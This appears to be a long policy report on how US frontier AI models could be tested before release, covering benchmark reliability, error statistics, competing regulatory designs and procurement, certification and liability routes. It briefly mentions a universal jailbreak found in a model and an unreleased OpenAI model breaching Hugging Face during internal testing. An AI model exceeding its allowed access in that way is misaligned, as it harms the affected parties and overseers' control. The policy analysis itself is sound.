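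Outsiders can't find mistakes in test tasks they can't see. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu raised this objection to the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The Director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors. The body could also publish old tasks after replacing them, except those that would help an attacker.

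Tests also become less informative when models get too good at them. By May 2026, AISI had found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in its set of shorter cyber tests. The longest would take a person 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how the models would handle harder work. Such a test can still show that a model is above a danger threshold, as long as the threshold is below the level of the hardest task. But once every frontier model is above the threshold, a rule based on it would block them all, and it becomes more useful to ask whether their safeguards hold.

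### How often a good test would be wrong

Even a test that met all six criteria would make mistakes. Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models a year, that 2 of them are dangerous, and that the test correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the dangerous and the safe models. In an average year, it would block 1.8 dangerous models and miss 0.2. It would also block 1.8 of the 18 safe models, so half of the blocked models would be safe.

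The body could instead require a second test, equally accurate, to confirm any failure before it refused a model. Over ten years, with 200 releases of which 20 were dangerous, the average results would be:

| | One failed test blocks release | A second test must confirm the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 18 | 16.2 |
| Dangerous models released | 2 | 3.8 |
| Safe models refused | 18 | 1.8 |

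The second test would prevent 16.2 safe models from being refused but let through 1.8 more dangerous ones. It is worth having if releasing a dangerous model is less than nine times as bad as refusing a safe one. It would help less than the table shows if both tests shared faulty tasks, because they would tend to give wrong results for the same models.

Kaur derives the bar for release from the same comparison of harms. If a dangerous release is 50 times as bad as a needless delay, a model should go on sale only when the odds that it is dangerous are no more than 1 to 50. In the example, the models that pass the first test include 0.2 dangerous ones for every 16.2 safe ones, or odds of 1 to 81, which is low enough. But a regulator worried about an engineered pandemic might consider a dangerous release 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay. For that danger, passing this test would not justify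 a release.

No single level of accuracy makes a test reliable enough to block a release. Someone has to decide how many safe models the country will delay to stop one dangerous one, and that decision is as much political as technical.

### What a clean record proves

Testers often report that they tried to make a model misbehave and it never did. Statisticians weigh such a result using the rule of three. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

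Suppose that testers make 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses all of them. If the model complied with an average of one in 100 such requests, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the model complies with no more than about 1 per cent of such requests. At that rate, a model that received 50,000 of them would comply with about 500.

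Rarer failures take far more testing. Testers need about 3,000 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out one in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 items. Such sets are useful for showing that a failure is not common, but they provide very little evidence about rare, catastrophic failures.

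The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 requests were 30 requests, each worded in ten ways. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same request, Kaur's correction would count the 300 trials as about 158 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 1.9 per cent. The requests must also resemble what attackers will try. Kaur found that two well-known public test sets differed clearly from a sample of 9,089 real user queries. But most of those users were not attackers, and no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

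Skilled attackers can get more information from fewer attempts. If an expert spent a week attacking each model and succeeded against 90 per cent of dangerous models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones, a failed attack would be nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence when distinguishing a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails half as often. If the expert also succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, a failed attack would be only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model. Testers therefore need to try their methods on models known to be acceptable as well as on dangerous ones.

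Developers rarely publish enough data for anyone to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful responses and trials.

### Requiring submission before a pass mark

Some critics conclude that measurement methods are too immature to support pass-or-fail decisions. In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the blueprint relied on "measurement and definitions that do not exist". Testers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even cyber and biological capability, and the blueprint does not define "severe risk", although several of its provisions depend on the term.

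*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that a model could be approved for a good score on an outdated test while being riskier than the score implied. A bad pass mark could then be worse than none, because an official pass would reassure customers. The experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than one model's score on one day. They also want any new body to state plainly that confidence in its early results is only provisional.

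Supporters of acting now can accept nearly all of this argument, because it is mainly against pass marks. A duty to submit models and disclose the results can work with an imperfect test. In the example of 20 releases, the test wrongly fails 1.8 safe models a year. Each mistake would keep a safe model off the market if passing were required, but would lead to more testing and perhaps bad publicity if developers only had to submit and disclose. Legislators also have texts to copy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that American state bills and foreign rules already converge on safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment.

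Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. Requiring developers to submit models for testing before requiring the models to pass eases the dilemma, because it produces evidence while the tests mature. But until passing is required, a developer could still release a model that testers had just found dangerous. Developers could also keep calling the tests immature, so the law would still need to fix a date from which models must pass.

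That duty can begin at different times for different dangers. Cyber tests will probably be ready sooner than deception tests, because testers can watch a model break into a practice network, whereas to detect deception they have to work out why a model gave a false answer.

Evidence of danger is also easier to obtain than evidence of safety. If testers repeatedly get a model to break into a well-defended network with its public safeguards switched on, they have shown that it can, even if their benchmark is flawed. If they fail, they may only have lacked the skill or tokens to succeed. Congress could therefore start by letting an agency block a release when testers have reproduced one of a short list of dangerous acts. It could require every model to pass the tests later, once passing was good evidence of safety.

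### Evidence that would show a test is ready

During the voluntary stage, the standards body could practise making decisions. It would record a pass or fail for each model it received, under a rule it had fixed beforehand, and the developer could release the model either way. The supervising agency could then look for evidence like this, with the numbers here only as suggestions:

| Criterion | Evidence from the voluntary stage |
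|---|---|
| Validity | Models with worse results also give more help to people in controlled trials, or do more damage in realistic systems |
| Reproducibility | Two teams working separately reach the same verdict on at least 19 of 20 models |
| Full elicitation | Testers find the dangerous ability in positive controls, and doubling the token budget rarely changes a verdict |
| Secrecy | Models do about equally well on older tasks and on equally hard new ones that no developer has seen |
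| Stated uncertainty | Every report gives the number of trials, the number of failures and the margin of error |
| Discrimination | The strongest models still fail some of the hardest tasks, or the pass mark lies well below them |

The agency could not learn from the practice decisions alone what share of dangerous models the test would catch. If only two of 20 releases a year are dangerous, and nobody knows which, a useful record would take decades to build. The agency could instead mix positive controls, models already known to be dangerous, with the ordinary submissions without telling the testers. If the testers caught 27 of 30, the true catch rate would probably lie between 73 and 98 per cent. The agency would then know that the test was much better than guessing, but not that it caught 90 per cent of dangerous models.

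A year without an accident would be weak evidence that a test is reliable. Twenty releases without a disaster are consistent with a true rate of about one disaster in seven releases. The number of models tested is also weak evidence, because a body can run a bad test many times.

The agency would need the full results, including unflattering ones. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR said it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Agreements for the voluntary stage should let testers send everything to the agency, even if the public sees only part of it.

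A test can also become unreliable, as SWE-bench Verified did within two years. When the body replaces a test's tasks, it should run both the old and new versions on the same models. If the verdicts differ, the new version should be advisory until the testers find out why.

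## Choosing who may refuse a release

Even with a good test, somebody needs the power to act on a bad result. The main proposals of 2026 would give that power to an industry-funded body, to a government agency or, in emergencies only, to the Secretary of Commerce, with licensed private assessors monitoring the largest developers. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported in July that Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release. They disagreed mainly about whether the government should have the final say.

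### An industry body under a supervising agency

Under Hassabis's plan, a federally overseen body would both write the tests and decide which models pass. A Lawfare contributor proposed a FINRA-style regulator for frontier AI in April, and Google adopted the structure in June.

Supporters of this design point first to the shortage of qualified testers. Hassabis expected industry funding to attract them and to pay for the computing that large-scale tests require. A private body can also replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress. Amodei would give government the final say, but he accepted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs.

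For a few weeks this design looked likely to become federal policy. Hassabis called the signals from the administration "very positive" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it, according to the Bloomberg story, carried in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

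The plan would have given both AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. That mix has some merit because a bank that fears hackers has good reason to want strict cyber tests, but it has no special reason to care about tests for biological weapons.

The AI companies wanted more predictable treatment than they had received in June. Export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered the government's actions excessive. The plan left the hardest questions open, including what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, and what role the SEC would have in overseeing companies that were still private.

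The Treasury plan then changed and appears to have stalled. By mid-September, Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) described it as a plan for a body that would report to a Treasury official. After the draft executive order stalled, the three leading companies went on planning their Standards Authority without federal backing. There appear to have been no reports by early December that the Treasury plan had been adopted.

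The main objection to an industry body is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. As Axios pointed out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Hassabis's answer is the exemption for models below the frontier, along with independent board members and federal oversight. The exemption offers limited protection because a start-up would lose it on reaching the frontier, when the established companies would have the most to gain by slowing it down.

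Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed to accounting as an example of a stronger safeguard. The profession founded an international standards committee in 1973, and the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it changed. In 2001 the members of its standards board left their firms and began working full-time, paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else.

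That board only writes standards, however, and doesn't decide whether a particular product may be sold. If an AI body could keep a model off the market, the Constitution would probably require a government agency to be responsible for its decisions, so the body could not be wholly independent of the President.

### A government agency

Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He insisted that the government be able to block or reverse a release, but the testers could be officials, as at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or private organisations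 that the government authorises and inspects.

Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework alongside the essay. It would cover developers whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train and who earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act against a developer for any of four reasons:

- The developer did not complete and publish the required reports and evaluations.
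- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- An assessment found that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. These powers are milder than the comparison with aeroplanes suggests. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval before a new design can carry passengers, but the framework does not clearly require an agency's approval before each release. It also presents these powers as options and suggests that legislators could begin with something lighter. OpenAI's own June blueprint went less far, since the evaluator could not block a deployment.

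The American AI Security Act comes closer to aviation-style approval. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reported that the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations for the models it covers, in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, the developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

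The bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with the option of taking 30 more. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway, a rule known as default approval.

If a developer submitted a model on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March to test it, or until 30 April with the extension. If on 20 April the NSA recommended better protection against misuse, the developer would have to make the changes before launch, however long they took. If the NSA had not finished testing by 30 April, the developer could launch the next day.

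Under default approval, the government can't block a model by doing nothing. But whether a model is fully reviewed before release also comes to depend on the NSA's staffing. If the agency could finish two reviews in 60 days and five developers submitted models in the same week, three models could reach the public without a completed review.

Gottheimer favors using the NSA because, he argues, outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about clearances, since a tester who is unaware of the weaknesses foreign intelligence services are trying to exploit may not know which of a model's abilities matter most. But the government can grant clearances, so this is also an argument for clearing more private testers.

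Opponents of an agency worry most about political control. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, and Gadinis wrote that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has since answered to the White House. A president could press the agency to clear a friendly company's model quickly and find fault with a critic's. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which did little to ease this worry. The worry also applies to an industry body that reports to the SEC or the Treasury.

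Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency could act only on the four listed grounds, not on its own view of the risk, and would have to treat models of equal capability alike. It might also have to ask a court to impose any penalty, though temporary restrictions would be available when a catastrophe was imminent. In that case, a judge would see the evidence before most restrictions took effect. These protections would limit favouritism in refusals better than in approvals, because a company that gets lenient treatment will not sue over it.

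### Licensed private assessors

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would use private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. Assessors would compete for work, and Fathom, which supports the bill, welcomed it as the start of a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers. Competition lets assessors try different methods, and Commerce can revoke a careless assessor's licence without closing the whole system.

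The bill's sponsors also wanted to match the duties to a developer's size, as Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) explained. Each tier has its own duties as well as those of the tiers above it in this table:

| Tier | Who is in it | Before or at release | At other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Publish a report on the model | Report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
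| Large | Over three years, has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development | Have a current registration with Commerce | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Over three years, has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development | Nothing further | Have a licensed assessor report at least every six months |

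A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A new laboratory that had spent $12 billion but earned $40 million would therefore be in the lowest tier, even if its model were the most dangerous in the world. The laboratory would not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not respond if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. Hassabis's benchmarks would be more likely to identify such a model, because they measure what it can do.

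The bill requires very little before a release. The report on a new model must describe its intended uses and restrictions and give the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but the developer can publish this report at launch. The annual audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The licensed assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, but does so on a regular schedule rather than for each model. Commerce could demand an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model.

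The assessor would send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. A summary and a redacted copy would become public within 30 days of the developer receiving the report. Commerce could specify by regulation when corrections become mandatory. The bill contains a duty to publish and a continuing duty to submit to assessment, but it does not make a favourable report a condition of release.

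The bill would also have the assessor apply an unusual standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor would therefore have to estimate how much good a model might do, perhaps in medicine or science, as well as how much harm. Two competent assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about these estimates.

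### Emergency orders and state laws

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether or not the developer had released it. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. An assessor that found such a risk to be imminent would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

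Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing and would get a decision by 10 April. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. It would lapse by 15 April unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Anyone who broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

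The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until that order was issued, it could challenge a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose six weeks of sales without a judge ever examining the evidence. This is a serious drawback, though probably a necessary one if the government is to act quickly in a real emergency.

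Section 8 would also protect developers from improvised restrictions. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials cited such a risk to repeat June's restrictions on Anthropic without following section 8, a court could declare the restrictions unenforceable. A president could still give another reason, such as the danger of espionage, but would then have to defend it.

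Section 9 would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the section's targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

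This override, or pre-emption, has drawn strong criticism. Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called an earlier draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its broader pre-emption made it harmful overall. Anthropic argued that Congress should not displace state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. The sponsors reply that the clause covers only subjects the bill itself regulates. That is a fair reply where the federal duty is stronger than the state one, but not where it is weaker.

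On 19 November, Trahan released a revised outline that partly addressed the critics' objections. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it would override state laws only where they protect people less than the federal law. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that it would also expand incident reporting. Developers whose AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, would face further disclosure and audit requirements. None of these reported changes would make an assessor's approval a condition of release.

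### Whether the assessors would be strict enough

Developers would choose and hire their own assessors, so they could look for the most lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring assessors to prove their independence from the AI industry. Commerce would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, which would address the problem more directly.

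There may also be too few assessors. The conservative newsletter amuse compared the bill to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. It proposed that Congress publish waiting times, let developers carry valid evidence from one assessor to another, and require assessors to give reasons for a refusal. These are good suggestions even for readers who don't share its dislike of regulation. The bill would require GAO to report on the assessor market every year, but this would not train more assessors. Developers would not have to hire an assessor until at least a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client, which would give others a little time to enter the market.

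### The designs compared

| Design | Who tests | Who decides | What happens on refusal | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, once passing is required | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body, under federal oversight | The developer cannot deploy the model in the US | Not specified |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator, or eventually a government agency | An agency, or a court at its request | Fines, a ban on further models, or limits on existing ones | The developer, through fast court review |
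| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, through the NSA's recommendations | The developer generally cannot deploy until it carries out the recommendations | MeriTalk reports no appeal procedure |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors for large developers, and licensed assessors for very large ones | The Secretary of Commerce, in emergencies only | The developer must suspend or restrict the model | The developer, at a Commerce hearing and then in federal court |

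A legislature could combine the designs in the table. An industry body could write the tests, licensed assessors could run most of them, and the NSA could handle the classified ones. The power to refuse a release should probably go to a public agency that can refuse only on grounds listed in the law, must give its reasons, and has to defend them in court. If an industry body held that power, a company's competitors could keep its product off the market, which they should not be able to do. Assessors paid by the developer would have reason to avoid refusing. The legal limits on the agency would make political pressure easier to see and resist, though they would not remove it.

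### The case against any mandatory gate

Some critics think no institution should have the power to refuse a release. Their first objection is the cost to new companies. If preparing for a review costs $20 million, that is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion, but 40 per cent for one with $50 million. The newsletter amuse cited a Cato Institute study by Joshua Levine that described audit procedures as prone to regulatory capture. It also reported that Vice President JD Vance was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules. Exemptions for small developers reduce their costs but, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers show, can also exempt a dangerous model.

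Delay is expensive for large companies as well. If a model would bring in $10 million a day, a 60-day review would delay $600 million of sales, some of which would go to a rival instead. The public would also wait longer for any benefits from the model, such as finding software flaws before criminals do. The extra delay would be shorter for a developer that already gives testers a month with its models, if that testing and the review ran at the same time.

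Competition with China makes the administration more worried about delay. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems, and AI-related shares fell. Claims Journal reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. A US rule could cover Chinese models offered in America but not those offered elsewhere. If an American developer delayed its release in every country, not just in America, a Chinese competitor could reach customers in India or Brazil two months earlier. Those two months would hardly affect a developer with a year's lead over its competitor, but they might matter a good deal to one with a three-month lead.

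Opponents of a gate can also point to what companies do without one. Gadinis noted that, through its internal review of sensitive uses, Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a way to get round the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. In the spring, METR spent a month with unreleased models at four laboratories. But Gadinis observed that nobody independent checks whether the companies follow their own procedures, and he wants auditors to do so against a written standard.

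In June, the government restricted Anthropic's models and obtained changes to OpenAI's without any law that required testing, so developers are already exposed to political decisions about releases. This weakens the best argument against making market access conditional on testing, which is the fear of political control. A narrow statute could protect developers by setting deadlines, requiring written reasons and allowing judicial review. But a broad or badly drafted statute would give the same officials more power and a stronger legal defence for their decisions.

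### The administration and the next Congress

The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", but Axios reported that officials privately admit a completely hands-off approach is untenable. Vance said in September that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly". Its formal policy is still June's voluntary review and September's voluntary Accord, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

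No mandatory testing bill was close to becoming law in early December. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that he hoped for a November hearing and that a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December. No such vote had been reported by 4 December. The American AI Security Act is with the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

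Democrats will then control both chambers. In November they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. But AP found no clear agreement on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. Trahan may advance her bill without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes as of 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues.

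Ted Lieu of California, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He has also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. As Broadband Breakfast explained, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents that occur outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

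A binding bill could also face a filibuster in the Senate and a veto from President Trump. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Senate Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Supporters could try to attach testing rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, as members of both parties are trying to do with chip export controls in the annual defence bill.

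Audits and disclosure have a better chance of becoming law than a power to refuse releases. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that they already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Developers and safety advocates have not reached similar agreement on a general duty to pass a test before release.

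## Ways to require testing without a federal licence

Testing can become hard to avoid even without a federal licence. Governments already decide which products their agencies buy, which equipment employers may install and what companies may export, while courts and insurers decide who pays after an accident. Any of these decisions could depend on whether a model has passed a test. Most of them affect only sales, so a developer could still release an untested model. Export control can do more, and in June 2026 it took a leading model off the market worldwide.

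### Government purchasing

An agency can refuse to buy a model that has not passed a test. The closest precedent is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. The White House budget office set it up in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

On the traditional route, a cloud company first works out how much harm a breach of its service would do. If the harm would be moderate, the company must put in place more than 300 security controls from a NIST catalogue. An accredited private assessor, usually paid by the company, tests the controls and writes a report. An agency then decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can reuse the same evidence, and the 2022 statute requires them to presume it is adequate. The company must keep reporting on weaknesses in its service and be reassessed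 every year.

An AI version would spare a developer with 20 federal customers from taking 20 different tests. The President could also start it without Congress. Trump already set conditions on the models themselves in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The clause on mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 would not stop him from adding a safety test. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warned in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that "voluntary" terms tend to end up in procurement standards and contracts even without new legislation.

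The pressure on a developer to accept testing depends on how much it sells to the government. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, including $600 million from federal agencies. If testing would cost it $800 million in delayed sales to other customers, it would do better to give up its federal sales. But if banks and defence contractors that spend another $3 billion a year with the developer copied the government's rule, it would accept testing.

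A developer could also sell the government a tested version and release an untested one to everyone else. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover the public version too, which is legally riskier. Courts blocked President Biden's 2021 vaccination requirement for contractors' employees in much of the country, partly because they doubted that his purchasing powers extended that far. The rule would also work only if agencies followed it. GAO found in 2019 that 15 of 24 agencies did not always use FedRAMP to authorise their cloud services.

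Officials can use the same buying power to punish a company. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation generally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). A federal judge paused the designation, but an appeals court refused to suspend it in a separate case. With a published test, a developer would at least know what it had to do to keep its federal customers.

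### Certification that other rules require

Private certification of electrical products has become almost compulsory in the United States, although no general federal law requires manufacturers to get it. In 1894 William Merrill founded what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), with money from fire insurers, to test electrical equipment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, requires employers to use approved electrical equipment, which for most equipment means certified by a nationally recognised testing laboratory. Many states and cities also enforce the National Electrical Code, and their inspectors look for the same certificates. Manufacturers can therefore legally build uncertified equipment that most American employers are not allowed to install.

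OSHA's rules once named two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual. In 1988 OSHA began accepting any laboratory that met its criteria. A laboratory needs suitable staff and equipment, must be independent of the companies that make or use the products, and must check factories after certifying their goods. OSHA recognises each laboratory only for particular test standards. An employer can use a custom-made machine without a laboratory's certification if the manufacturer has found it safe and the employer keeps the test data.

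An AI rule of this kind would apply to the user of a model. A bank regulator could tell banks to let only certified models change the software that runs their payment systems, and FERC could order NERC to write a similar standard for power companies. Regulators with the right authority could begin now, though they would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments first. They would also have to wait until someone recognises laboratories to test frontier models.

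Recognising laboratories would also reduce the kind of trouble states have in adopting each new edition of the boiler code. A rule requiring a current certificate from a recognised laboratory would need fewer amendments, although the Constitution may limit how much an agency can delegate to the laboratory.

This method works well mainly in regulated industries. A regulator could act against a bank that ignored the rule, but the rule would not stop a criminal from using an uncertified model for a cyberattack. It could make power stations and payment systems safer without doing much to limit what the public can do with a dangerous model.

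### Lawsuits and insurance

A law can also reward developers that pass a test by protecting them in court. California considered three levels of protection while it debated SB 813. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, also supports the federal FRONTIER Act.

The bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025 offered the strongest incentive. The state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model hurt someone, its developer would have had civil immunity, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and described it as an affirmative defence, which means the developer would have to show that it qualified.

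By May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). An injured person could still win, but would first have to produce evidence that the developer had been careless. The bill did not pass that year. In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a new version would change the legal protection and that similar bills would follow in other states (Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025)).

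The 2026 version of SB 813 at first proposed a state commission. By June, the bill would have had the commission write two sets of standards, one for meeting existing law and one for going well beyond it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. Legislators then dropped the commission, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much smaller bill on 9 September.

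The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", along with procedures for suspending them. Developers may pay these auditors, but not on terms that depend on the result. No developer has to hire one before releasing a model. If somebody sues, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can hear about the audit and decide how much it matters.

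The signed law offers a much weaker reward than either version from 2025. Suppose a developer expects a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, an average cost of $10 million a year. Immunity would save it the full $10 million. A presumption of care would save it $5 million if it halved the chance of losing, and evidence of an audit would save it $1 million if it reduced the chance by only a tenth. A developer that cared only about lawsuits would therefore pay $3 million a year for a certificate under either 2025 version, but not under the signed law.

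But the legislature had good reason to weaken the protection. Immunity makes people injured by a certified model bear their own losses, even if the certifier missed an obvious danger. It also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to developers. A presumption is a reasonable compromise once the tests are good, because it rewards testing but still lets a court hear evidence that the developer was careless. Any state legislature could adopt one now for lawsuits under its own law.

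Insurers can encourage testing without a statute by charging less to cover tested models or refusing to cover untested ones. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer bases its premiums on plants' safety grades. Since January 2026, standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies have been available to American insurers. An insurer could remove the exclusion for customers who use a certified model, which would give those customers a reason to press developers for certification.

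Insurance works best for losses that happen often enough to price. An insurer can learn from thousands of small claims about bad advice or faulty code, but it has no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, and one might cost more than the company is worth. A large developer can also go without insurance unless the law requires it. Insurers might therefore make testing common for everyday risks long before they could do much about catastrophic ones.

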